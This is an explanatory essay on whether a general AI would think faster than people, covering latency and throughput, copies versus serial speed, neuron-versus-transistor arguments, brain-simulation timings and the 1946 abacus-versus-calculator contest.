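# Would an AI Think at Human Speed? The Evidence from Tasks Computers First Failed at and Then Did Faster

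## The question, and how thinking speed is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a hypothetical AI system that could do any mental work a human professional can do. Much of the writing about AGI concerns when it might arrive and how people could control it. How fast it would think gets less attention, although many predictions about its effects depend on its speed.

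Suppose an AI can do everything a research scientist does at her desk in a year, and do it as well as she does. It can read the literature, choose a problem, design experiments, analyse the data and write up the result. That work could take the AI a year, a day or a century. If it takes a day, the AI thinks about 365 times as fast as she does, and if it takes a century, it thinks at a hundredth of her speed. In all three cases we could say that the AI is as capable as a scientist, because that describes what it can do but not how long it takes.

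People work about eight hours a day and an AI need not stop, so an AI that thought exactly as fast as a scientist would finish her year's work in about four months. Published figures sometimes combine this factor of three from longer hours with the gain from faster thinking. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, imagine AI researchers 50 times faster than people. That figure includes the factor of three, so faster thinking accounts for a factor of at most 17.

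### The human-speed assumption

The simplest answer is that one AI would do as much thinking as one person in the same time. Forecasters adopt this human-speed assumption mostly for convenience, because it lets them treat AIs as additional workers, and economists already have models of what happens when the number of workers grows.

An older example is Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Davidson defined AGI as AI that performs nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and counted a task as automated only once there was enough computing power to run AI copies in place of everyone doing it. In the median simulation, AI went from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. These milestones don't specify how long an AI spends on a task.

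The 2024 essay *Counting AGIs* explains why a headcount is attractive. It estimates the AGI population by dividing the available computing power by the amount that one AGI needs. An AI that works ten times as fast as a person counts as ten human workers, so the total doesn't show speed separately.

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used this method in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. It estimated that OpenAI's models generate about 19 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the units in which language models read and write, and each is often a short word or part of one. Epoch AI assumed that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which makes OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. It then tried a different conversion, based on software tasks that take a person an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically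 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on such a task, which lowers the count to between 2.4 and 24 million. The combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it covers only the tasks that AIs could already do. Epoch AI acknowledged in a footnote that it had glossed over how fast the systems run.

That omission doesn't affect a count of total work. The text that 7 million workers would produce is the same amount whether 7 million AIs write it at human pace or 70,000 write it at a hundred times human pace. The omission matters when estimating how soon a particular piece of work will be ready.

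Sceptics have used the same unit. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) required AGI to cost less than $25 per "human equivalent" hour. They treated speed as a separate condition, that AGIs learn faster than people do, and gave it a 40% chance. If they had treated that condition as certain, their overall estimate would have risen from 0.4% to 1%.

Other forecasters drop the assumption. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that can do the best human researcher's job "but faster", and cheaply enough to run many copies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of AIs working at 10 to 100 times human speed. His grounds, which *Counting AGIs* quotes, were that existing models could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps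 twenty. However, Greenblatt and Lifland allow that the first AIs able to do research might be fewer and slower than in their scenario, because each would use so much computation on a problem, though they expect both the number of AIs and their speed to improve quickly.

### Latency, throughput and serial speed

Latency is the time from the start of one task, or one step of a task, to its result. Throughput is the work finished per unit of time, including work done in parallel. Serial speed is the number of steps a system completes per second when each step depends on the result of the one before.

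A language model's basic step is a forward pass, one run of the neural network from input to output, which normally produces one token. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single line of reasoning advances one token at a time. A company can still run many separate lines of reasoning on the same chips at once. *An optimistic 2027 timeline* explains that this saves money because one token needs only a little computation and the system costs the same to run however much it is doing. This batching raises throughput but doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner.

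People often quote two hardware figures in place of these measures. Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor runs per second, around a billion for current chips, and comparisons between transistors and neurons usually start from it. FLOP/s is the number of arithmetic operations, on numbers with a fractional part, that the hardware performs per second. Ege Erdil, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, pointed out that the capacity to handle many requests at once comes from FLOP/s and has little to do with clock speed. Erdil estimated that a forward pass of a leading language model took between 100 billion and a trillion operations, so a chip's clock speed is not a measure of how many thoughts it produces per second.

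### A thousand copies and a thousandfold speed

Suppose an office has 1,000 letters to translate, and each takes a person an hour. A thousand AIs working at human speed finish in an hour. One AI that thinks a thousand times faster spends 3.6 seconds on each letter, so its throughput is the same. Now suppose the job is a mathematical argument of 1,000 steps, where each step takes a person an hour and depends on the one before. The fast AI still finishes in an hour, but the thousand slower AIs take 1,000 hours, about six weeks without a break, because only one of them can work at a time.

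Most real work falls between the letters and the proof, and even a small part that must be done in sequence limits how much extra copies help. If a tenth of a 1,000-hour project has to happen in sequence, a thousand copies need 100 hours for that tenth and just under one hour for the rest, so the project gets done only about ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Extra copies therefore can't fully substitute for speed, because they don't shorten a chain of dependent steps, although a single mind that is fast enough can do the work of many by taking jobs in turn.

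Hardware lets a company run fewer copies of an AI at higher speed, but total output falls. Davidson's *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a short piece from 2023, assumed that total output would stay the same, so that instead of 10 million AIs at human speed, a company might run a million at ten times that speed or 100,000 at a hundred times. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, calculated the tradeoff for 1,000 chips of a kind that a leading company might have in 2027, running a model with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). At one extreme, every chip holds its own instance of the model and serves 440 copies at once. Producing one token for each of those copies requires moving 16 terabytes out of memory at 720 terabytes a second, so the 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. At the other extreme, every ten chips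 share an instance that serves only ten copies, which gives 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each.

Making each copy 30 times faster therefore cuts the number of copies by a factor of 440, and total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. The company also can't keep increasing speed this way, because spreading one copy over all 1,000 chips would, according to Dean, cause severe delays in communication between them.

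How much the difference between more copies and faster thinking matters to a forecast depends on how easily the work can be divided. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, treat the two separately when they model AIs taking over AI research. In their scenario, 30 AIs of equal ability replace each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast, so total labour rises 900-fold. One of their estimates uses a simple economic model in which *N* times as many researchers multiply the pace of software progress by *N*^0.3, while researchers who think *s* times as fast multiply it by *s*^0.5. The speed exponent is below 1 because progress also needs computing power for experiments, which stays fixed. The exponent for extra researchers is lower still because people working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. The 30 copies therefore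 contribute a factor of 2.8 and the 30-fold speed a factor of 5.5, or about 15 together.

Other ways of making up the same 900-fold labour give quite different results in that formula:

| AIs per human researcher | Speed of each (person = 1) | Pace of software progress multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 900 | 1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 15 |
| 1 | 900 | 30 |

A forecaster who counted 900 workers and assumed human speed would predict about half the acceleration that the 30-by-30 mixture gives. If the AIs thought at a tenth of human speed, the same amount of labour would produce about a third of the mixture's acceleration. The exponents are rough guesses, and Davidson and Houlden, who also drew on surveys of researchers, settled on 8 as their median for the initial speed-up. A harsher penalty for parallel work widens the gap between the benefit of more copies and the benefit of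 more speed. One commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's piece uses an exponent of 0.4 for the value of extra workers, as about the harshest in use. At that value, having 50 times as many researchers helps only as much as having the original number think five times as fast. With the corresponding exponent of 0.6 in Davidson and Houlden's model, it helps as much as having them think about ten times as fast.

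### Speed at equal quality

The speed ratio is the time a person takes to do a task divided by the time the machine takes to do it at the same quality. A ratio of 1 is parity, and the machine is faster when the ratio is above 1.

The condition about quality is the most important part of that definition. Without it, a program that prints random letters would count as writing faster than a novelist, because it can fill a book in a second. If a machine's first attempt falls short, its time has to include the retries and any checking and repair a person does afterwards. The ratio can also change with the standard required. A system may draft a passable summary far faster than an expert, but be slow to produce one of expert quality, or unable to do so.

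Timing a whole task is a better way to compare speeds than comparing rates of writing, as Epoch AI's numbers show. Its figure for human thought, 380 words a minute, is about 8 tokens a second, so a model that writes 100 tokens a second seems twelve times as fast as a person. But if the model needs 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, and writes them one after another, it will take between 17 minutes and 2 hours 47 minutes. That makes it between 3.6 and 0.36 times as fast as the person. The human rate is also uncertain. *Counting AGIs* collects benchmarks that range from 1.16 tokens a second, for typing, to 13.33, for a generous estimate that adds up a person's thinking, speaking and writing. By those benchmarks, the same model would seem anywhere from 7 to 86 times as fast as a person.

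The length of task an AI can handle is also easy to confuse with its thinking speed. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo proposed rating AI systems by the time given to human experts, so a "1-year AGI" would beat experts who had a year for each task. Ngo deliberately left out how long the AI itself runs and how many copies of it are used.

For any task and any standard, a machine may be unable to do the work, do it more slowly than a person, or do it faster. If it can't do the work, it has no speed ratio. Ngo expected the main obstacle to be getting an AI to do a task at all, since an AI that could do it would almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. But a process that uses little computing power can still be slow. How long machines remain slower than people after they first succeed at a task is an empirical question.

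### The inference from history

One reading of the record is that the slow stage hardly exists. Hendrycks (2023) argued a strong form of this view in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Developing an AI that can do a certain task at all can take a long time, Hendrycks wrote, but once the software is capable, AIs "often become much better than any human almost immediately", and growing computer power then widens the gap. The example was Go, at which programs struggled for years and then quickly overtook the best players. Hendrycks attributed this to hardware, which offers speed, memory and focus that brains cannot match.

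The scientist's job depends on core reasoning, the general thinking used to understand a problem and decide what to do, as distinct from special-purpose tools such as a calculator. By this argument, if core reasoning follows the pattern, then soon after an AI could do a year of her work at all, it would do it in days or less, and forecasts that assume human speed would be badly wrong.

Hendrycks wrote "better", though, which does not necessarily mean faster. If a Go program beats a champion when both have the same time on the clock, it has played better, but the win doesn't show how much faster it could play at the champion's level. "Almost immediately" is also vague without a number. To test the pattern, we need to know, for each task, when a machine first met the human standard, how long it took at that point compared with a person, and how many years passed before it matched human speed.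 Arithmetic, weather forecasting, chess and Go have the longest records. Those for reasoning in text, software work, mathematics, code-breaking and laundry folding are more recent. People who have looked at such cases disagree about whether they form a pattern.

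## Neurons, transistors and the case for much faster thought

An older argument for fast AI compares the parts of brains and computers instead of their records on tasks. Brains compute with neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses (spikes) along fibres to junctions (synapses) with other neurons. The transistors in chips are electronic switches that switch millions of times faster than neurons spike, so a mind that ran on transistors might think much faster than a brain.

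### From Turing's margin to a factor of 10,000

The comparison dates from the paper that proposed the Turing test, in which Turing (1950) estimated that the machine parts most like nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He treated the difference as a "margin of safety" that would let a program use inefficient methods and still keep pace with a person in conversation, not as evidence that machines would think a thousand times faster than people. He therefore expected that machines might not need to become any faster, and that the hard part would be the programming.

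By 2014 the gap had grown to a factor of 10 million. In a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the peak rate of neurons at about 200 spikes a second and the clock speed of a modern processor at about 2 billion cycles a second. He concluded that brains can't quickly do any computation that needs a long sequence of operations, and that a mind with both fast sequential processing and the brain's ability to recognise patterns could do many cognitive tasks far more efficiently.

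Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares turned the comparison into an estimate of thinking speed in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and explain it in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the book's website. They start from a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second and allow 1,000 sequential cycles for the work of each spike. The chip can then do the work of a million spikes in sequence every second. Even the fastest neurons fire only about 100 times a second, so the chip is 10,000 times faster. Bostrom's figures of 2 billion cycles and 200 spikes a second give the same answer, because both are twice as large.

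The 1,000 cycles are steps in sequence, not the number of transistors needed to replace a neuron. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine hundreds of transistors representing the state of one neuron and changing that state 1,000 times in a row during a single spike, for instance because the strength of the pulse changes at 999 places along its route. They consider this generous. The figure, they say, covers only the information a spike carries, not the computation that decides whether the neuron fires. Neuroscientists have no agreed number for that computation, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if purpose-built circuits needed well over 1,000 sequential steps to do it. They aimed to show what physics allows, using current transistors as a lower bound.

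Predicting an actual AI's speed from that calculation requires further premises. The hardware must have enough circuits to handle all the neurons at the same time. A single circuit that handled 100 billion neurons one after another, at 1,000 cycles each, would need about 28 hours to advance the whole brain by one spike. Data must also reach the circuits without long waits. Finally, the AI's reasoning must take roughly as many sequential steps as the brain's does. An AI that needed 10,000 times as many would use up the entire speed advantage, which was Turing's margin of safety, and think no faster than a person.

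The figure for the brain is uncertain too. A neuron that rarely fires can still respond to its inputs within milliseconds, so its firing rate doesn't measure how quickly it responds. If the brain completes 1,000 steps a second instead of 100, the factor of 10,000 falls to 1,000. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, point out that the brain has no central clock, and that its activity rises and falls at many frequencies, from about 5 to 80 cycles a second, in different regions at once.

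### What a chip does in a cycle

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil objects that a chip does nothing useful in one cycle. His example is Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second. Reading or writing data in its nearest shared memory takes about 30 cycles, and the next level of memory takes 200 to 350. A neural network mostly performs matrix multiplications, which combine a layer's inputs with its parameters. Because delays from memory and from setting up each operation add up, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes the A100 about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 cycles. One that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds, or 141,000 cycles.

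A large language model has around 100 layers, and each layer needs at least two matrix multiplications in sequence. At 100 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications in a forward pass take 20 milliseconds. At that rate the model generates 50 tokens a second, which Erdil compared to human reading speed.

Erdil's objection is strongest against the premise that data arrive without long waits, because on real chips, waiting for memory and starting operations take up far more cycles than Yudkowsky and Soares allowed for. But the figure of 50 tokens a second also reflects a choice about cost. A company willing to waste most of a chip's capacity could run each multiplication in the minimum 4.5 microseconds. The 200 multiplications needed for each token would then take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model could write about 1,100 tokens a second, before counting any delay in communication between chips.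 Dean's projection for 2027 chips arranged for speed is similar, at 1,350 tokens a second. So roughly a factor of 20 in Erdil's estimate comes from economics, and the rest from how engineers build chips and models.

In the discussion below the post, Erdil added that there is a tradeoff between speed and quality. A network with fewer layers finishes each pass sooner, but its output is worse. GPT-4 took longer per token than the earlier GPT-3.5, but Erdil thought it fair to say that GPT-4 thinks faster on any difficult task. Erdil accepts that AIs can come to think faster than people, but expects this to come from better software and more total computation, and doesn't expect them to think 10 million times faster.

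### Comparing total computation

Erdil would rather compare how much arithmetic brains and machines do. A common estimate puts the brain at the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, about the same as one H100, the successor to the A100, though the brain uses 20 watts and the H100 uses 700. A forward pass of a leading language model takes between 10^11 and 10^12 operations, so Erdil calculated that a computer with the brain's capacity could run the model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. On this measure, the models of the time didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. Erdil would say AI thinks faster in an important sense if all AIs together did far more arithmetic than all human brains. By the same estimate, the brains of 8 billion people do the equivalent of 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, or about one H100 per person.

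This comparison helps predict how much thinking AIs will do in total, but it is less useful for predicting how soon one AI will finish a long argument. For example, the brain may do 10^15 operations a second, but it does them in a very large number of places at once, and nobody can write 1,000 tokens a second.

The estimate of 10^15 is also weak. Its best-known source is a report for Open Philanthropy, which Carlsmith (2020) summarises in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. Carlsmith put most weight on a method that counts signals between cells. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and on Carlsmith's preferred figures each neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times a second. Spikes therefore arrive at synapses 10^13 to 10^15 times a second in total. If each arrival takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to model, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith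 separately allows 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron for modelling whether it fires, which gives the same range.

Another method starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and scales up to the whole brain. If the retina only detects edges and motion, as the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed, the whole brain does between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations a second. But neural networks that predict the retina's actual output are much larger, and scaling up from them gives 10^16 to 10^20. One detailed network model of a single neuron suggests as much as 10^21 for the brain. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to match the brain on any task, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%.

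By Erdil's figure for the H100, one chip could do the work of 100 brains at the low end of the range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Matching one brain would take 100 chips at the high end and a million at 10^21. Carlsmith leaned towards the lower numbers, partly because neurons are noisy and redundant and partly because evolution couldn't redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith also warned against reading the figure as the brain's equivalent in FLOP/s. An engineer can work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to build a bridge across a river that now has only a steel one, but it isn't clear what it would mean for some number of bricks to be equivalent to the steel bridge.

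Counting arithmetic also ignores the work of moving data around. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains with computers on internal communication, using a benchmark that counts how many links in a network a machine can follow per second. It estimated the brain's rate at between 0.18 and 6.4 × 10^14 links a second, higher than the supercomputers of the time by less than a factor of ten. The brain therefore looks comparable to a single chip in arithmetic but more capable than a supercomputer of that time in communication.

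### Three replies to Erdil

One reply is that engineers could build different chips. A commenter on Erdil's post, who works on hardware for running AI models, proposed giving every connection in a neural network its own multiplying circuit. A model with 175 billion parameters would need 175 billion such circuits. An H100 has the equivalent of about 564,000, so the machine would need 310,000 times as much silicon. But each layer would take only a few cycles, and the commenter estimated that the model would run one to two million times faster than a brain.

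Erdil answered that the speed of light would limit the clock speed. A chip with 10^15 of these circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so the whole chip couldn't keep to a clock faster than about 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer replied that people would build separate clusters of chips, each handling a layer and passing the result along through optical links, rather than one chip with one clock. Even if a signal had to travel a kilometre at each of 200 steps, the trips would take 0.67 milliseconds per token, a thirtieth of Erdil's 20 milliseconds.

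Two premises of the 10,000-fold estimate do hold for specialised chips: a step can take few cycles, and every neuron can have its own circuit. The same engineer doubted that anyone would pay for such chips, because slower systems that share hardware between users earn more from the same silicon and electricity.

Another reply is that signals can travel much faster in electronics than in nerves. Nerve fibres carry spikes at 120 metres a second or less, as Bostrom noted in the passage from AI Impacts, while light travels at 300 million metres a second. A brain can't be much more than half a metre wide if signals are to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. An electronic system with the same delay could be as large as a dwarf planet. This supports the premise that data can reach the circuits quickly, at least as far as physics is concerned. In the 4.5 microseconds that an A100 needs for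 its smallest multiplication, light travels 1.35 kilometres, and the chip is only a few centimetres across. Most of the delay must therefore come from how the chip organises its memory and starts its operations, which engineers can change. How far they can reduce it for a very large model remains open.

The most interesting reply is that, for a given circuit, a higher clock speed means more power and more heat. Another commenter on Erdil's post compared the power brains and chips use per unit of volume. A high-end processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if it is a millimetre thick. The commenter put the brain at 10 watts in 1,000 cubic centimetres, or 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre, which is 100,000 times less. With the more usual figure of 20 watts, it is 50,000 times less.

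On this view, neurons are slow because an animal has to feed its brain. With only 20 watts available, it is efficient to spread the work over a huge number of slow parts. The slowness then has nothing to do with how hard thinking is, and a designer with a large electricity supply could run the same computation much faster. This answers the objection that comparing neurons with transistors is arbitrary, because it explains why neurons are so much slower.

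But the power reply overstates the gain in speed, because some of the extra power only makes up for a chip's lower efficiency. By Erdil's figures, an H100 uses 35 times as much power as a brain to do the same number of operations in the same time. The reply also depends on someone finding out what computation the brain does, or finding another that works as well. The commenter acknowledged this, saying that the speed would come once people could run the right computation on silicon at all.

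### The 100-step rule

In the 1980s the computer scientist Jerome Feldman used the slowness of neurons to constrain theories of how the mind works. A person can recognise a face, or judge whether a sentence makes sense, in about half a second. A neuron needs around five milliseconds to combine its inputs and respond, so half a second allows only about 100 neural steps in a row. Researchers call this limit the 100-step rule. Nobody knew how to write a conventional program to recognise a face in 100 instructions, so each step in the brain must involve very many neurons working at once. Bostrom, in the AI Impacts passage, suggested that anything the brain does in under a second might take only a few dozen steps. Trazzi and Yampolskiy put the time to process a complex image at up to 100 milliseconds, which allows at most 20 steps.

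The rule makes fast machine thought look harder in one respect, because a machine that imitates the brain needs an enormous amount of parallel hardware, and a high clock speed can't substitute for it. But the rule also implies that a quick judgement takes only a short chain of steps, which makes fast thought look easier. If 100 steps are enough, and each takes 1,000 cycles on a chip that runs a billion cycles a second, a machine with enough circuits could make the judgement in a tenth of a millisecond, 5,000 times faster than a person.

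Erdil's language model has about the right depth for a comparison, with 200 multiplications in sequence. One forward pass takes 20 milliseconds and a person needs half a second, so the model is 25 times faster if it can make the same judgement in a single pass. But models often write intermediate text before answering, made up of reasoning tokens, each of which takes a pass. At 25 tokens the model equals the person's speed, and at 1,000 tokens it takes 20 seconds, 40 times as long as the person. So even if we knew the exact speed of the hardware, we would still need to know how many passes the model needs for thinking that a person does in one go.

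The 100-step rule applies only to quick judgements. An hour of concentrated thought has room for 720,000 neural steps, and nobody knows how many of them have to happen in sequence for the person to reach the same conclusion.

### Timings of simulated neurons

Simulations of neurons offer a partial test of the hardware argument, because we know how long the same activity takes in biological neurons. A simulator advances in small time steps, often a tenth of a millisecond. At each step it updates the state of every neuron, collects the spikes, sends them to the right processors and adds their effects to the neurons that receive them.

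In 2013 researchers in Japan and Germany used the K computer, then one of the world's most powerful machines, to simulate 1.73 billion neurons connected by 10.4 trillion synapses. The network was about 1% the size of the human brain's. According to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes on 82,944 processors, which is 2,400 times slower than a brain. The researchers connected the neurons at random because they wanted to test the technology rather than learn about the brain.

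Small networks run much faster. A model from 2014 represents the circuit beneath one square millimetre of cortex, the brain's outer layer, with about 77,000 simplified neurons and 300 million synapses. Laboratories have competed to run it quickly ever since, and *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects the results. At first, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. SpiNNaker, a machine designed at the University of Manchester to simulate neurons, matched biological speed in 2019, and by 2023 a cluster of 35 specialised boards ran the circuit at 20 times biological speed. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, October 2026) reports a record of 22.7 times biological speed, using four AI chips from the company Graphcore.

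The largest detailed simulation of a real brain region runs slower than the region itself. In 2025 a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki modelled the whole cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, the successor to the K computer. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Each neuron is modelled as a branching tree of interacting compartments. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that a second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute.

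| Year | Hardware | Neurons | Synapses | Time for one second of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | K computer | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 40 minutes |
| 2018 | One graphics chip | 77,000 | 300 million | 1.8 seconds |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker | 77,000 | 300 million | 1 second |
| 2023 | 35 specialised boards | 77,000 | 300 million | 0.05 seconds |
| 2025 | Fugaku | Almost 10 million | 26 billion | 32 seconds |
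| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 77,000 | 300 million | 0.044 seconds |

Yudkowsky and Soares allow 1,000 cycles in sequence per spike, while the record simulation from 2026 uses about 815,000 for a neuron that fires 100 times a second. The simulation runs at 22.7 times biological speed, so each step of a tenth of a millisecond takes 4.4 microseconds, or about 8,150 cycles of the Graphcore chips. The neuron has ten milliseconds between spikes, which is 100 of these steps. Part of the difference comes from the very fine time steps, which neuroscientists want and an AI may not need, and part from using chips designed for other work.

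Very little of that time goes into arithmetic. Schöfmann and colleagues found that updating the neurons was the smallest part of the job and delivering the spikes the largest. All the processors also have to wait for the busiest one before starting the next step. When the researchers doubled the number of chips from four to eight, the simulation slowed from 22.7 to at most 15.6 times biological speed, because the extra chips added communication and the calculation was already too light to gain much from them.

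Researchers in the field hope to reach 100 times biological speed, which would require each step to finish in one microsecond. Senk and colleagues note that one message takes five microseconds over an older type of supercomputer network and half a microsecond over a modern one. Graphics chips also take at least 2.5 microseconds to start an operation, and one leading simulator starts four at every step, which alone limits it to about ten times biological speed. Senk and colleagues think a factor of 100 is plausible on specialised hardware, but they expect ordinary processors to struggle to reach even ten without much better algorithms.

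Senk and colleagues report that one machine, BrainScaleS from Heidelberg University, does run 10,000 times faster than biology. It gives each neuron its own analogue circuit, whose voltages behave like the neuron's, so it doesn't have to work through a queue of calculations. It is the best evidence that the hardware argument is right about what electronics can do, and it is fast for the reason the engineer under Erdil's post gave, that every part of the network has its own circuit. So far, though, only a reduced version of the 77,000-neuron circuit fits on it. The newer BrainScaleS-2 chip holds 131,072 synapses, and Schöfmann and colleagues calculated that the full circuit would need more than 2,000 of those chips.

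### Why a brain emulation might start slowly

A faithful emulation would copy a brain's neurons and connections closely enough to reproduce what the brain does. The first one might run only as fast as a brain, or slower, even though emulation seems the most direct way to turn the speed of transistors into fast thought.

Researchers would probably try to simulate a whole brain as soon as some computer could hold the entire network, even if it ran slowly. The K computer used about a petabyte of memory, as much as 250,000 personal computers have, to simulate 1% of a brain. Markus Diesmann, who led that project, predicted in RIKEN's announcement that the next generation of supercomputers would make it possible to simulate a whole brain at the level of single cells and synapses. His prediction was about the size of the simulation, and at the K computer's pace, simulating one day of brain activity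 would take more than six years.

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation would need, and more detail takes more computation. The supercomputer Fugaku can do more than 400 quadrillion operations a second, according to GeekWire (2025), which is over 400 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain. Yet its simulation of a mouse cortex ran 32 times slower than real time. Carlsmith was estimating what it would take to match the brain's abilities, not to copy its cells, so this result doesn't refute his estimate. But someone building an emulation without knowing which details mattered would have to keep most of them.

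Size is also a problem, because 77,000 neurons need at least four Graphcore chips, and at the same density a human brain would need about five million. Distant regions of a brain exchange signals with longer delays, which would give the chips more time to communicate, but neighbouring neurons would still need to exchange spikes at nearly every step.

Energy may be the hardest limit, and it weakens the reply about power. Schöfmann and colleagues measured the energy used by a simulation at about 13 billionths of a joule for each spike that reaches a synapse. With Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^15 such events a second, simulating a whole brain at normal speed would need between 130 kilowatts and 13 megawatts. Running it 10,000 times faster would need between 1.3 and 130 gigawatts, and a large nuclear reactor supplies about one. Senk and colleagues put the brain's own energy use at between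 19 and 760 quadrillionths of a joule per event, so the simulation uses at least 17,000 times as much. That would offset much, and perhaps all, of the 50,000- to 100,000-fold difference in power density.

A whole-brain emulation that started out slow could speed up if chips and software kept improving. Simulations of the 77,000-neuron circuit at first took several minutes to reproduce one second of activity. Five years later they ran at the speed of biology, and four years after that they were 20 times faster. However, the experiment with eight Graphcore chips suggests that buying more of the same hardware wouldn't be enough.

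An AI that doesn't copy a brain avoids most of this computation. A language model doesn't simulate cells in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and its designers can leave out anything that doesn't improve its answers. But unlike with an emulation, there is no guarantee that the brain's own number of steps will be enough. A language model might need fewer steps than a person to solve a problem, or thousands of times as many, and we can't tell which from the speed of its transistors.

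## Arithmetic and weather forecasting

Computers most obviously outpace people at arithmetic. But calculating machines existed for about three centuries before they were faster than the most skilled people. Blaise Pascal built an adding machine in the 1640s, and in 1946 an expert with an abacus could still beat an electric calculator at addition.

### The abacus contest of 1946

On 12 November 1946, the US Army newspaper *Stars and Stripes* sponsored a contest in Tokyo. Private Thomas Wood, selected as the most expert electric calculator operator in Japan, competed against Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, a champion abacus operator from the postal ministry's savings bureau. *The Japanese Abacus* (Kojima, 1954) lists the results of every heat. A speed ratio below 1 means the calculator was slower.

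| Event | Heat | Matsuzaki, abacus (seconds) | Wood, calculator (seconds) | Winner | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: 50 numbers of 3 to 6 digits | 1 | 74.8 | 120.2 | Abacus | 0.62 |
| | 2 | 76 | 113 | Abacus | 0.67 |
| Subtraction: 5 problems, numbers of 6 to 8 digits | 1 | 60.4 | 90 | Abacus | 0.67 |
| | 2 | 60.8 (4 correct) | 96 (4 correct) | No decision | 0.63 |
| | 3 | 60 | 82 (4 correct) | Abacus | 0.73 |
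| Multiplication: 5 problems of 5 to 12 digits | 1 | 104.6 (4 correct) | 142 (4 correct) | Calculator | 0.74 |
| | 2 | 79 | 80 | Abacus | 0.99 |
| | 3 | 134.4 (3 correct) | 113.6 (4 correct) | Calculator | 1.18 |
| Division: 5 problems of 5 to 12 digits | 1 | 96.6 | 108 | Abacus | 0.89 |
| | 2 | 83.4 (4 correct) | 79 | Calculator | 1.06 |
| | 3 | 81 | 86.6 (4 correct) | Abacus | 0.94 |
| Mixed: 10 problems of all four kinds | 1 | 81 | 86.6 (4 correct) | Abacus | 0.94 |

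The abacus won four of the five events. The entry for the first multiplication heat must contain a misprint, because both men got four problems right and the slower one is listed as the winner. The *Nippon Times* also reported that the machine won at multiplication, so someone probably swapped the two times, in which case the true ratio would be 1.36. In another version of Kojima's table, a few times differ by up to five seconds, but the winners are the same.

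The calculator probably lost at addition because Wood had to enter every digit by hand. Fifty numbers of three to six digits contain about 225 digits, so Wood processed just under two digits a second and Matsuzaki processed three. Multiplication requires more calculation than addition for each digit entered. Entering two six-digit numbers takes 12 keystrokes, but multiplying them on paper takes 36 single-digit multiplications.

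Kojima quotes the Abacus Committee of the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry, whose findings fit this explanation. In multiplication and division, first-grade abacus operators beat the calculator on problems with up to about ten digits in total. The two were equally fast at ten to twelve digits, and the calculator's advantage grew with every digit after that. The Committee also said that these operators were twice as fast as the calculator at addition and subtraction, but Matsuzaki was only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and the Committee had an interest in promoting the abacus.

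The choice of human baseline also matters. In 1952 Yoshio Kojima, an abacus master, added ten ten-digit numbers in 13.6 seconds by moving the beads of an imagined abacus, or about 1.5 seconds per addition. In Computerwoche's *ENIAC co-inventor explodes myths*, J. Presper Eckert estimated that a person with pencil and paper needs about 10 seconds to add two ten-digit numbers. Abacus operators kept winning contests against electric machines until at least 1959, according to the Slide Rule Museum's *The $1 Lightning Calculator*.

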